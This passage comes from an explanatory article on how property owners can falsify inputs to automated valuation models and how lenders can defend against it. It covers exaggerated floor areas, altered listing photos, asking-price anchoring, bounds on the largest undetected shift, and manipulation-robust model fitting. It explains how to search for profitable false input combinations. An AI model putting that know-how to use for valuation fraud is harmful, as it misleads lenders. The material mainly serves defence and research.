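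Kireev and colleagues studied yes-or-no decisions, where an attacker can stop as soon as the answer changes, but a price has no such stopping point. Suppose each false square metre raises the seller's chance of being caught by two percentage points. The expected profit is then about £26,000 for 12 square metres and £34,800 for 24, and falls beyond that. The size of lie a lender should expect therefore depends on how steeply the risk of detection rises with each false square metre.

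### What people already alter

Listing photographs are the best-measured case. Coraly, a company that makes AI tools for estate agents, examined roughly 40,000 main photographs from four US property websites in the first quarter of 2026. Nearly 11% showed signs of digital alteration, and more than 90% of those had no visible disclosure, according to Real Estate News' *How should MLSs, portals address AI-enhanced listing photos?* (2026). Since January 2026, California law has required agents to disclose such changes and link to the original image. New York City has proposed disclosure rules for rental listings (Fortune, 2026).

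Most of these changes probably make little difference to a valuation. Coraly found a replaced sky in 69% of the altered images. Kitchens and bathrooms, where a fake renovation could add significant value, had alteration rates below 1%. Coraly's chief executive writes in Online Marketplaces' *Real Estate Agents Are Among The Earliest AI Adopters In Any Industry* (2026) that the company's detection is probabilistic and its figures are estimates. In his wider sample of 217,694 images from 23 websites, about one in fifteen showed AI enhancement. Object removal was the rarest kind of enhancement, but he considers it the most serious because the missing object may be a pylon or a neighbouring building.

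The study counts edits meant to attract human buyers and didn't test whether any changed an AVM's estimate. It does show that agents already have the editing tools and that altered photographs usually reach the public without a label. An AVM that takes pictures from listings will receive some of these images even if nobody is trying to mislead it.

*Proptech Rides to the Fight Against AI-Driven Rental and Mortgage Fraud* (Russo, 2026) reports an estimate by the data company Cotality that 1 in 118 US mortgage applications, or about 0.85%, shows signs of fraud. It also reports that Cotality's risk index rose by 8.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Cotality sells services to lenders, and its estimate covers every kind of fraud, including false incomes. The share that involves the property's features could be much smaller, although the estimate also misses any fraud that left no visible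 signs.

The same article is more useful for the cost column. The head of LoanLogics, a mortgage-software company, told Russo that AI can now generate convincing bank statements, so lenders have to check them against other sources. The chairman of a tenant-screening company said much the same about tax forms and driving licences. Both men sell fraud detection, but if they are right, a lender that estimated the cost of a forged document at several hundred pounds a few years ago should lower that estimate.

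RISMedia reported in 2015 that users had updated the records of more than 50 million homes on Zillow since 2006. Many of these edits must have been honest corrections, but the count doesn't separate them from exaggerations. Zillow encourages owners to correct their records because its estimate is more accurate with complete data, but dishonest owners can use the same open form to exaggerate.

### An asking price is an input too

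Unlike the other inputs, the asking price can't be false, because it is whatever the seller chooses to ask. If the model treats it as evidence of value, a seller who asks £500,000 for a home worth £400,000 can raise the estimate without lying.

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, followed about 800,000 homes on Zillow in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh for two years. The site's estimates jumped towards the asking price as soon as a home was listed. In Pittsburgh, the average estimate for these homes rose from $223,000 before listing to $249,000 after, close to the average asking price of $253,000. After listing, the estimates also followed asking prices more closely.

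A listing brings new facts as well as a price, and those facts could explain part of the jump. A Zillow spokeswoman told Inman (2018) that new facts, such as a corrected floor area, were the usual reason for a change. According to Zillow's current help page, the model uses the list price, although the estimate "does not simply mirror" it. Fu and colleagues tried to rule out a third explanation, that the whole market had moved. They compared homes whose pages they collected one day before listing with others collected one day after, and found a slightly stronger link to the asking price in the second group.

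An owner who lists a home at an inflated price, with no intention of selling, can raise both the estimated value and its confidence score. Asking prices are usually close to sale prices, so a vendor that bases its FSD on past errors will find smaller errors among listed homes and state a smaller FSD for them. A lender can avoid this by using an estimate made without the asking price.

For a seller, a higher public estimate may be worth having even if no lender uses it. Fu and colleagues measured how estimates affect prices using three changes Zillow made to its model in 2019, which moved estimates for reasons unrelated to any one home. A 1% higher estimate before listing led sellers to ask 0.73% more. Once the home was listed, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.08% for a given asking price. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing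 Market?*, used a similar method and found a larger effect, with an extra $10,000 on the estimate adding about $1,500 to the price.

An overvalued estimate can also hurt the seller. *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* finds that sellers of homes with overvalued estimates ask too much, later cut the price by 2% and wait three days longer on average. Their homes still sell for more than similar homes with undervalued estimates, but the sellers are also more likely to withdraw them from sale.

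### Sellers who choose among the errors

An owner can accept an offer that is too high without changing any input. In Kireev and colleagues' terms, the cost is close to zero, so even a small gain makes this worthwhile.

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) studied the US companies that buy homes this way, such as Opendoor and, formerly, Zillow Offers. Recorded features and location explained over 80% of the variation in prices in these companies' deals, but only 68% in other sales. Ordinary buyers evidently use information that isn't in the records, such as the view or the state of the house next door, and the owner has it too.

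The companies seem to know about the problem. Buchak and colleagues found that they bought nothing from the quarter of homes that were hardest to price, even in cities where they were active. They earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price homes they did buy. In the researchers' model, the companies' market share would fall from roughly 5% to just above 1% if they could judge a home's quality only by its recorded features. Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just over 5% can be enough to attract sellers with problem homes.

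Buying below the estimate reduces the average overpayment by less than the discount. Buchak and colleagues found that the companies paid 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar homes. In the earlier example of a company with an FSD of 8%, well-informed sellers caused it to overpay by an average of 6.4%. With a discount of 3.6%, the share of owners who accept would fall from half to a third, but the average overpayment would still be 5.2%, because the owners who drop out are those with the smallest overestimates. Real companies do better than this because many of their sellers accept a low price in return for a quick sale, whether or not the company has overestimated their home's value.

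Zillow Offers lost nearly $900 million before it closed, according to Columbia Business School. Piskorski presents the loss as something his research anticipated. Knight, who leads RICS's work on data and AI, suggests that the AVM may have been accurate overall while sellers "clustered on properties that were not favourable" to Zillow. Both explanations fit the research, but market volatility and the need to predict renovation costs may also have contributed. Nobody has published a breakdown of the losses by cause, so the amount due to selection by sellers is unknown.

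### When estimates influence the prices they learn from

If buyers and sellers rely on an estimate, some of its error ends up in the sale price. The vendor then measures the estimate against that price and understates the error. At the 15% reliance found by Malik and Manzoor, an estimate that is £36,000 too high because of a false floor area raises the sale price by £5,400, so the vendor records an error of only £30,600. If every home's sale price absorbed 15% of the estimate's error, an FSD measured at 8% would correspond to a true FSD of 9.4%.

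Malik and Manzoor model this effect as a feedback loop. Smaller measured errors lead the vendor to publish narrower ranges, people rely more on estimates with narrow ranges, and the measured errors shrink again. If nobody corrects for this, sale prices end up equal to the estimates and unrelated to what buyers would otherwise have paid, while the stated confidence reaches its maximum.

Malik and Manzoor's evidence for such overconfidence in practice is weak. When Zillow updated its model in June 2021, the average width of its published ranges rose from 22.7% to 24.7% of the home's value, even though average errors fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. Malik and Manzoor think the earlier ranges may have been too narrow, but Zillow could have had other reasons to widen them.

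Fu and colleagues are less worried, having simulated a market of 10,000 similar homes and raised every estimate by an average of 20%. Asking prices and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks, because each step passed on only part of the error. Real prices behaved similarly after the pandemic reached the US in March 2020, with differences between districts fading within months. Malik and Manzoor also expect the error on any single home to fade, but they are concerned that the vendor overstates its accuracy in general. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* summarises another study, which finds that the estimates benefit both buyers and sellers on balance and raise sellers' profits by an average of 4.36%.

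The more immediate concern with crafted inputs is how many other homes' estimates one false sale can raise. Malik and Manzoor found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the estimates of about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more. This is a correlation, and part of it may reflect a real rise in local prices. Even so, a developer who owns 25 unsold flats in one block could gain $50,000 on paper by overpricing a single sale by $10,000. The gain from a false comparable therefore depends on how many similar homes the same person owns, which a lender won't see if it values only one flat at a time.

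### Calculated attacks on working systems

In these cases from the market, owners edit their records, agents replace the skies in photos, and sellers accept offers that are too high. None of these people used a program to search for the most profitable false row. The calculated attacks by Arce, Kireev and their colleagues all took place in laboratories.

A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A successful attack would look like an ordinary overvaluation with a good confidence score, and the lender might notice only if the borrower defaulted years later. Lenders and vendors also have little reason to publish the details. But where four or five features dominate the estimate and an owner can type in a larger floor area, a program that searches for misleading inputs would help an attacker little. It would help more once lenders checked the obvious features,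 because the attacker would then need to find a profitable combination of the others.

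## Checking inputs before the model values them

If an owner can type in a larger floor area, checking that number will often protect a lender more than improving the model. The lender can run the cheapest checks first. Rules about which values are possible cost almost nothing and apply to every application. The lender then compares the fields with each other, looks for outside evidence and examines the photographs. Throughout, it records who supplied or changed each value.

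### Possible values

A type check confirms that each field holds the type of value the model expects, such as a number, a date or a yes-or-no answer. It should also distinguish "no balcony" from "nobody recorded whether there is a balcony". A range check rejects impossible values, such as the 99th floor in Oslo's data.

When Bull, Butnaru and colleagues compared two national records of floor area in *Producing admin-based property floor area statistics for England and Wales* (2022), they removed homes of 5 square metres or less and homes above 500. Such a wide range catches misplaced decimal points but few deliberate falsehoods. The absurd claim of 379 square metres in the invented town would pass. Narrower ranges for each type of home would catch it, but would also reject more homes that really are unusual.

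The Florida Department of Revenue grades its checks on the property data that counties submit. A low-grade flag means the county should look at a field that may not need correction, while a higher grade means it should review and correct the field promptly. A lender could similarly reject a negative floor area but only query a flat listed at 300 square metres.

### Values that fit together

Consistency rules compare fields in the same row and flag contradictions, such as five bedrooms in 30 square metres or a kitchen remodelled before the house was built. Room counts are a useful check on floor area because the two rise together. Bull and colleagues found the correlation so strong that they left the numbers of rooms and bedrooms out of their model.

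If a home has an earlier record, the same rules can check the new record against it. *An Analysis of Errors in the Energy Performance Certificate Database* (Hardy and Glew, 2019) applied them to energy performance certificates, which homes in England and Wales need when they are built, sold or let. It flagged homes whose certificates differed on whether the building was a house or a flat, whether it was detached, or which storey a flat was on. It also flagged unlikely changes, such as from double to single glazing.

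About 27% of certificates had at least one flag, and Hardy and Glew estimate that 36–62% contain an error. Many flags concerned things like floor construction, which would hardly affect a price. The rules also couldn't identify which of two conflicting certificates was wrong, so they usually flagged both.

These rules need little computation, but somebody has to maintain the exceptions. For example, Bull and colleagues found that the two national records agreed on 98.6% of houses but only 55.2% of maisonettes, probably because energy assessors may record a maisonette as a flat. The rules also miss false inputs that describe an ordinary home, such as one of 100 square metres, 1 km from the station.

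### Comparison with an outside source

The lender can work out some inputs without asking the owner. In the invented town, the owner of a home of 80 square metres, 4 km from the station, claimed 100 square metres and 1 km. This raised the estimate from £325,000 to £475,000. If the lender takes the distance from a map, the calculation (in thousands of pounds) becomes:

value = 400 + 30 − 45 = 385

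The lookup costs almost nothing and removes £90,000 of the £150,000 error. It works as long as the address is right, which the lender can check against the title deed.

Floor area requires a record made by someone else. Suppose a register gives 80 square metres and the lender accepts claims up to 10% higher. The largest claim that passes is 88 square metres, which gives:

value = 400 − 6 − 45 = 349

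The remaining error is £24,000, or 7.4% of the true value. This is less than the £30,000 by which sale prices ordinarily scatter around the formula. Ordinary errors roughly cancel over many homes, but these errors would not if many borrowers claimed the maximum.

Registers rarely describe a home's condition in useful detail, but aerial photographs provide some evidence. *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2024) used condition ratings that software produced from photographs taken from aeroplanes. The ratings covered roofs, yards, driveways and debris, and the researchers matched them to 98% of the homes in their Atlanta data and 90% in Memphis. Owners can't edit these photographs, although they can tidy their yards. In a separate national survey, exterior and interior condition had a correlation of 0.67, so a home in good condition outside is more likely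 to be in good condition inside, but not certain to be.

Two records may agree because both rest on the same mistake or lie. An earlier listing often repeats what the owner told the agent. Even a tax register may contain floor areas that nobody measured on site. For example, if an owner refuses to let an assessor measure an extension, the Maryland Department of Assessments and Taxation tells the assessor to try building plans, permits or aerial images.

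A new measurement is stronger evidence, and it is getting cheaper. Fannie Mae, which buys US mortgages from lenders, cites phone apps that can measure a house and draw its floor plan as one reason for requiring appraisers to follow a single measuring standard. The lender still has to make sure the user scanned the right house.

### How often the records are wrong

For *EPC Accuracy Research Project*, Few, Godoy Shimizu and colleagues (2026) sent an expert to resurvey 45 British homes. The floor area on the energy performance certificate (EPC) was significantly wrong in 16 of them, the age band in eight and the number of habitable rooms in four. Two certificates had counted a garage or an outside store as part of the home. The sample is small, but a larger study also found errors in floor area. Spec, a property-technology company with a commercial interest in better measurements, studied 532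 London homes (Property Road, *Up To 2.5m EPCs Are ‘Likely To Be Inaccurate’*) and found that one certificate in four misstated the floor area by more than 10% (reallymoving, *Inaccurate EPCs*).

American appraisers also report different attributes for the same home. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu's *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias* compared appraisers' reports on 3.5 million homes between 2013 and 2017. The reported floor areas differed by more than 100 square feet (9 square metres) for a quarter of the homes and by more than 300 square feet for a tenth. Appraisers agreed on the number of bedrooms for 85% of homes but on condition for only 32%, although their condition ratings usually differed by just one step on a six-point scale.

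That 32% understates how reliable individual appraisers are, because the study has about six reports per home and one differing report is enough to count as disagreement. If reports were independent, appraisers who each gave the usual rating 83% of the time would produce the same result. That 83% is still below the standard set by IAAO, the assessors' professional body, which calls for descriptive data to be coded correctly at least 90% of the time. Boone (2016), in *Speaking the Same Language with Data*, notes that the standard is hardest to meet for quality grade and effective age, which require the assessor's judgement.

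### How honest errors cause false alarms

Most mismatches have innocent causes. Sacramento Appraisal Blog's *Why is there a difference in square footage* (2011) lists builders who reported the wrong area, plans that changed during construction and extensions built without a permit. In one case, an appraiser recorded a 45-foot wall as 38 feet. Records also go out of date. The tax register that Bull and colleagues used doesn't include an extension until the home is sold, and an energy certificate lasts ten years. Two homes that Few and colleagues found had grown by 46% and 35% since their certificates were issued.

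Two records of a home's floor area can differ even when both are correct. The British tax register measures houses to the outside of the walls, but for flats it counts only the usable area of the rooms. Energy certificates use the internal area for both. The median flat therefore has 43 square metres in the register and 55 on its certificate, a difference of 28%. A lender that allowed a 10% difference between the two would flag the typical flat.

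The lender can correct for the definitions before comparing. Bull and colleagues fitted this formula to the homes in both records:

certificate area = 14.0 + 0.93 × register area

They subtract 17.9 for houses and bungalows, and add 1.9 for homes in England. An English flat with 43 square metres in the register should then have about 56 on its certificate. Many homes still don't match closely after this correction. The table uses their results to show the choice facing a lender who checks certificate areas against the register. Each square metre is worth £3,000, as in the invented town.

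| Largest difference accepted | Honest homes flagged | Largest false gain that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m² | 59% | £15,000 |
| 10 m² | 31% | £30,000 |
| 20 m² | 12% | £60,000 |

The real false-alarm rates would be slightly higher, because Bull and colleagues had already removed the 2% of homes with the most extreme differences. Suppose 1% of applicants exaggerate the size of their home by more than 10 square metres. With a tolerance of 10 square metres, the lender would catch them all, but only about 3% of the applicants it flagged would have lied. A flag is therefore enough to justify questioning an applicant, but not refusing them.

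A mortgage lender can ask fewer questions by ignoring claims below the recorded floor area, since a borrower gains nothing from them. This should remove roughly half of the false alarms. The lender can also value the home with both the claimed and the recorded area, and ask only if the difference would change the loan. Common measuring rules should help in the longer run. In North Carolina, agents and appraisers work from separate guidelines, according to NCREC, the state's real estate commission, although the two define living area in the same way.

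### Photographs

A photograph can be misleading because it is old, has been altered or shows another home. To check for this, the lender can compare it with earlier listings and street-level images, search for copies at other addresses, and read the date stored in the file. Some cameras and editing programs also attach a signed history of changes, using the C2PA standard. An intact history is good evidence of how the file was made, but a missing one proves little because many websites strip such data from the pictures they publish.

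Alteration checks look for traces in the image, such as a patch whose noise, compression or lighting differs from the rest. Compressing or resizing the file weakens these traces, as does photographing the altered picture on a screen. There is little evidence on how reliable such software was on property photographs in 2025 and 2026, and Coraly describes even its own counts as estimates. A lender should therefore measure a detector's error rates on its own photographs, including compressed copies, before relying on it.

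Even a low error rate adds up when an application includes many photographs. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of unaltered photographs, and its errors are independent, an honest borrower who submits 20 has a 64% chance of at least one flag. Many correct flags will also be for unimportant edits, such as a replaced sky.

Asking for new photographs may be easier. The lender's app can request a specific view, such as the kitchen from the window, and send the picture directly from the camera. This takes the borrower a few minutes and makes old or edited pictures much harder to use. A borrower could still leave a damp wall out of the pictures, so the lender should choose which rooms to see.

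### A record of who changed what

The lender can store each input's value and source, who entered it and when, and any earlier values. This doesn't stop a first lie, but it makes repeated attempts visible. An owner who corrects a floor area once has probably found a mistake, while one who enters five floor areas in an afternoon may be looking for the most favourable valuation. Storage is cheap, and most of the cost comes from protecting personal data and having someone review the patterns.

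Eriksen and colleagues could study misreporting only because their data had an identifier for each home and each appraiser. They looked at homes that one appraiser had used as comparables several times. When the buyer of the home under appraisal had agreed to pay more than an AVM's estimate, the appraiser described the same comparable as 4 square feet smaller on average, and in slightly worse condition. Making a comparable look worse helps to justify a higher value for the home being sold. A difference of 4 square feet would go unnoticed in a single report, but the pattern was clear across millions. Borrowers with small deposits whose appraisals contained such an understatement were 6–15% more likely to fall seriously behind on their payments.

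However, counting inconsistencies is a poor way to identify appraisers who misreport deliberately. Eriksen and colleagues estimate that 65% of appraisers report at least one fact inconsistently for a quarter of the properties they appraise. The direction of the errors is more informative, since honest mistakes should not consistently help the sale go through.

Keeping the evidence behind a number also helps. SEAI's *Floor area*, a guide for Irish energy assessors, requires them to record every dimension on a sketch of the site. An auditor can then find a mismeasured wall without remeasuring the whole house.

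### The largest error that can pass

For a linear model, a lender can calculate how much protection the checks give. Let wᵢ be the amount the estimate changes when input i rises by one unit, and let tᵢ be the furthest that input i can be from the truth and still pass. A false row then changes the estimate by the sum of each wᵢ times the error in that input. To make this as large as possible, the attacker moves every input to its limit, upwards if wᵢ is positive and downwards if it is negative. The result is:

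largest shift = |w₁|t₁ + |w₂|t₂ + … + |wₙ|tₙ

In the invented town, floor area contributes £3,000 × 8 = £24,000. If the map can be wrong by 100 metres, distance contributes £30,000 × 0.1 = £3,000, for a total of £27,000. Without the map, the owner could claim to live next to the station, and distance alone would contribute £120,000. The lender should therefore reduce the largest term first, because tightening the floor-area check would achieve little while the distance remained unchecked.

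Consistency rules can only lower the total, because they may forbid some combinations in which every input is at its limit. If the model predicts the logarithm of the price, the same sum limits the change in the logarithm, so a total of 0.07 means the predicted price can rise by at most about 7.3%.

Errors in the register add to the tolerance. If the register wrongly lists the 80-square-metre home as 88, a 10% allowance lets the owner claim 96.8, and the floor-area term rises from £24,000 to £50,400. An error of this size is realistic, since the typical gap between the two British records, after correcting for definitions, was 14.6 square metres.

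### Why a non-linear model needs a search

The calculation works because each extra square metre adds the same amount to every home's estimate. With decision trees, the estimate moves in jumps. Suppose it rises by £20,000 at 85 square metres. For a home of 80 square metres, a slightly larger floor area doesn't change the estimate, so the measured sensitivity is zero and the formula gives no shift. But a claim of 88 square metres still passes the check and raises the estimate by £20,000.

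The effect of one input can also depend on another. Suppose a model adds £30,000 for a lift if the flat is on the sixth floor but nothing if it is on the ground floor, and adds nothing for height without a lift. A tester who starts with a ground-floor flat with no lift and changes one input at a time will find no gain, but changing both inputs raises the valuation by £30,000.

The tester therefore has to search through combinations. With trees, one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds is enough, but ten inputs with ten such intervals each give ten billion rows. A quicker method takes the highest value that each tree could give within the tolerances and adds these up. The total is never too low, but it may be too high, because one tree might give its highest value at 82 square metres and another at 87.

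For a neural network, the tester can use a step-by-step search like the one Arce and colleagues used on wine ratings. An attacker could achieve any shift the search finds, but a larger one may exist, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the model is safe.

### Inputs that nobody can verify

Some inputs have no affordable check. Suppose the town's model also uses condition, which the owner reports as good or poor. Good condition adds £40,000, half of the homes are in each group, and sale prices still scatter by £30,000 around the estimate. The lender has three alternatives to believing the owner:

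- It can drop the input and value every home as if its condition were average.
- It can cap the input's influence, for example by letting condition change the value by £20,000 instead of £40,000.
- It can price the risk. If one owner in five with a poor home claims that it is good, then 10 of every 60 such claims are false. The lender deducts a sixth of £40,000, or about £6,700, from every home reported as good.

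The table compares the results in thousands of pounds. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimate and the sale price.

| Treatment of the claim | Typical error if everyone is honest | Typical error if one in five lies | Overvaluation of a poor home reported as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe it | 30.0 | 32.6 | 40 |
| Price the risk | 30.4 | 32.1 | 33 |
| Cap it at half | 31.6 | 32.9 | 30 |
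| Drop it | 36.1 | 36.1 | 20 |

Dropping the input reduces accuracy the most and still overvalues every poor home by £20,000, even when nobody lies. Owners of poor homes would then be the keenest to accept the lender's figure. Deducting an amount for the risk of lying gives the smallest average error when people lie, but it undervalues the good homes of honest owners, and the lender has to know how common lying is. If half of the owners of poor homes lied, the right deduction would double to £13,300. A cap doesn't require this estimate, so it is safer for a lender with little history of fraud.

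Real losses could be larger or smaller than in this example. Kireev and colleagues measured losses for models that make yes-or-no decisions rather than predict prices. Zhu and colleagues found that AVM errors were 4.35 percentage points larger for homes in poor exterior condition than for otherwise similar homes in good condition. However, adding condition to their regression barely helped explain the size of the errors, raising the explained share from 14.2% to 14.3%. Neither study shows how much accuracy an AVM would lose if it ignored condition, so a vendor still has to measure that itself.

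A lender can often avoid the choice by valuing the home as if it were in poor condition. If that figure supports the loan, the owner's claim about the condition doesn't matter. Otherwise, the lender can pay for a visit.

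## Training the model to expect falsified inputs

Input checks have to tolerate small differences, so they always leave some room for lying. The vendor can account for these lies when fitting the model by working out how owners would respond to each possible set of weights, then choosing the weights that give the smallest errors after that response.

### A game in which the modeller moves first

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Here the modeller sets how much the model adds for each feature, and the owner then decides what to report. An ordinary fit to past sales doesn't account for the owner's response, because it assumes that people will keep describing their homes as they did before.

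In the same invented town, the lender looks up the distance to the station on a map but has no record of floor areas, so it relies on the owners. An extra square metre is really worth £3,000, and sale prices scatter around the formula by £30,000. Half of the owners report the true area, and the rest exaggerate it by 4 square metres for every £1,000 that the model adds per square metre, or 12 square metres at the usual £3,000. The table compares three versions of the model, with errors in thousands of pounds.

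| Model | Typical error if everyone is honest | Typical error if half exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit, £3,000 per square metre | 30.0 | 39.3 |
| £3,000 per square metre, every estimate lowered by £18,000 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| £2,630 per square metre, average home's estimate lowered by £13,900 | 33.9 | 33.9 |

Lowering every estimate corrects the average overvaluation but undervalues honest owners' homes. The last version also reduces the weight on floor area by 12%. This cuts the gain from lying by 23%, from £36,000 to £27,800, because owners exaggerate less and each false square metre adds less. But if every owner were honest, the typical error would be £3,900 larger than with the ordinary fit.

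If every owner exaggerated by the same 12 square metres, the lender could simply deduct £36,000 from every estimate. The remaining errors arise because the modeller can't tell who is exaggerating. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, make this point for any number of features. They assume that the cost of altering a feature rises with the square of the change, so a person's most profitable response is:

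reported features = true features + C⁻¹β

Here β is the list of weights and C describes how hard each feature is for that person to alter. In the town, C⁻¹ is 4 for owners who exaggerate and zero for honest ones. The modeller then chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the reported features.

A vendor could instead wait for falsified inputs to appear in its data and then refit the model. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three features, of which the most predictive was also the easiest to alter. An ordinary fit had a squared error of 0.25 on honest data and about 4,200 once people altered their features in response to the model. Refitting cut the weight on the most predictive feature almost to zero, so people stopped altering it, and the next refit restored the weight. The error swung between about 1,500 and 4,200 in the early rounds and never settled. A model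 fitted to account for these alterations in advance had an error of 6.9 when people responded to it, but its error on honest data was 7.3, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary fit.

They chose these figures to show a case where manipulation does great harm. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), tested what happens when the modeller gets the costs of manipulation wrong. In a similar simulation, the error was 1.9 with the right costs and 10.8 when the modeller thought manipulation was twice as costly as it was and ignored links between features. The ordinary fit had an error of nearly 4,000, so even a rough estimate of the costs greatly reduced the error.

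### A pessimistic version for house prices

Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, apply the same idea to homes. Their example is an owner who understates the distance to the station. The model is linear, so its estimate for a row x is w·x, each feature multiplied by its weight and added up. The training data contain n ordinary homes and m homes whose sellers can falsify the features. The method has four parts:

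1. **The modeller's loss.** For ordinary homes with features Dᵢ and prices γᵢ, and falsifiable homes with reported features Xᵢ and true prices Yᵢ, the modeller minimises F = average of (w·Dᵢ − γᵢ)² + average of (w·Xᵢ − Yᵢ)². The model should therefore give the true price even when the row is false.
2. **The seller's target.** Each seller wants an estimate of Zᵢ = Yᵢ + ν, which is the true price plus some amount ν, and chooses the row that minimises (w·Xᵢ − Zᵢ)².
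3. **The similarity limit.** The false row must have a cosine similarity of at least δ to the true one. This is the cosine of the angle between the two rows when each is drawn as an arrow, and it equals 1 when they point the same way.
4. **The pessimistic assumption.** If several false rows serve the seller equally well, the modeller assumes that the seller picks the one that does the modeller most harm.

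If S(w) is the set of false rows that are best for the sellers when the weights are w, the whole problem is:

minimise over w the maximum over X in S(w) of F(w, X)

The pessimistic assumption makes little difference for a linear model, because two lies that give the seller the same estimate also give the modeller the same error. It would matter more for decision trees, whose estimates change in jumps. One lie might produce an estimate £10,000 below the seller's target and another an estimate £10,000 above it. The seller would miss the target by the same amount either way, but the higher estimate would cost the lender more.

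Benfield and colleagues tested the method on 414 homes with six features, including age and distance to the nearest station. They trained on 80% of the homes and falsified about a tenth of the rest, aiming for a price two standard deviations too high. The error was lowest with a similarity limit of 0.95 and two falsifiable homes in the training data. It was almost as low with 13 to 23 such homes, but rose to about the level of ordinary regression once there were more than 23.

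This evidence is encouraging but limited. A tenth of the test homes is only about eight, and the researchers compared many settings on the same test homes, so a new test would probably show a smaller gain. They plot one combined error for honest and falsified homes, which hides any loss of accuracy for honest owners. The formula for the test attacks uses weights labelled "init". If these are the ordinary model's weights, the sellers never had a chance to respond to the improved model.

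The result is sensitive to the number of falsifiable homes partly because the loss averages each group separately. Two falsifiable homes together count as much as all the ordinary ones. With about 330 homes in the training data, each has as much influence as about 165 ordinary sales.

A more serious weakness of the similarity limit is that it ignores size. A seller who doubles every figure in the row keeps a similarity of exactly 1. As the equations stand, a seller can reach the target by scaling up the whole row, whatever reasonable weights the modeller chooses. The modeller's squared error on that home is then always ν², so an exact solution would fit only the homes that can't be falsified. Benfield and colleagues instead look for a point that meets several necessary conditions, one of which involves adjusting the weights while holding the false rows fixed. Their improvement probably comes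 from this step, which resembles adding false rows with their true prices to the training data. A separate limit for each feature, such as 10% above the register, would avoid the problem.

### Does a feature that moves a long way resist attack?

The method also shows how far the simulated sellers changed each feature. In the housing data, they changed the distance to the station most, and the transaction date and longitude least. Benfield and colleagues conclude that date and longitude are the easiest features to exploit and that distance is the most resilient, because the sellers had to change it a lot to mislead the model.

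Benfield and colleagues' reading, that features which move further under attack are more resilient, may be the wrong way round for a linear model. The best attack within a distance limit changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the features that move furthest are the ones with the most influence on the price. In the invented town, one standard deviation of floor area is worth £60,000 and one of distance £45,000. Floor area therefore moves further and would count as the more resilient of the two, even though it affects the price more.

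Suppose the lender can check only one feature, floor area or distance, and the attacker can move a total of two standard deviations. With no checks, the attacker gains £150,000. If the lender checks floor area, the attacker can change only distance and gains £90,000. If the lender checks distance, the attacker gains £120,000 from floor area. The lender should therefore check the feature that moved furthest, as Arce and colleagues also recommended for their wine ratings. Longitude may have moved little because the model gives it little weight. A similarity limit differs somewhat from a distance limit because the home's starting values also matter, so the movements alone can't show which features are vulnerable.

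Changing one feature at a time gives a clearer answer. An owner in the town would have to misstate either an area by 20 square metres or a distance by 2 kilometres to gain £60,000. The lender can then ask which is easier to fake and which its checks would miss.

### A field experiment in Kenya

The best evidence on real people comes from consumer credit. Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that score them on how they use their phones, and some learn to improve their scores. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day. Regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install an app that recorded their phone use and paid them each week.

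They began by measuring how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks, the payment didn't depend on phone use. In others, the app offered a random reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. They estimated that outgoing calls were about 14 times as hard to manipulate as outgoing texts, and that incoming calls were more than twice as hard to manipulate as outgoing calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

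The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. They randomly assigned either a standard formula or one adjusted for manipulation, and either showed participants the formula or kept it secret. The standard formula for income deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.63 cents per call made. The adjusted formula deducted only 0.11 cents per text but still added 0.54 cents per call, because calls were harder to manipulate.

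The table gives the typical error of the payments in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics that the app tried to predict.

| Situation | Standard formula | Adjusted formula |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The adjustment increased the error by about 2% on honest behaviour, but reduced it by 11% when participants could see the formula. For income alone, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Björkegren and colleagues also calculate that, compared with keeping the standard formula secret, publishing it raised the error by 23%, while publishing the adjusted formula raised it by only 9.3%.

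When the formula was secret, the adjustment made almost no difference. Participants seem to have guessed badly, since 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the unprofitable direction, compared with 26% when they saw the formula. Homeowners can guess that floor area matters, so even a secret AVM is probably closer to the case where participants saw the formula.

The 2% loss of accuracy for honest users may not carry over to house prices. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so the formula had little accuracy to lose, while an AVM that gave less weight to floor area could lose much more. The researchers' model of behaviour was also better at choosing a formula than at predicting the damage. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard formula once participants saw it, but the actual error was $4.64. Participants also had to make real calls to change their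 scores, whereas an owner only has to type a number. Telling a larger lie may take barely more effort until it is large enough to fail a check.

A lender can hardly measure the cost of lying by paying mortgage applicants to lie. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tried asking people instead. The answers were crude. Among the behaviours used in the main formulas, the measured costs differed by a factor of up to 100, but the survey's estimates differed by a factor of only about 1.5. Even so, the researchers' model predicted that the survey-based formula for income would achieve about 80% of the possible improvement. It predicted no improvement for intelligence, where the possible improvement was tiny. The researchers didn't test these predictions by paying people according to the survey-based formulas.

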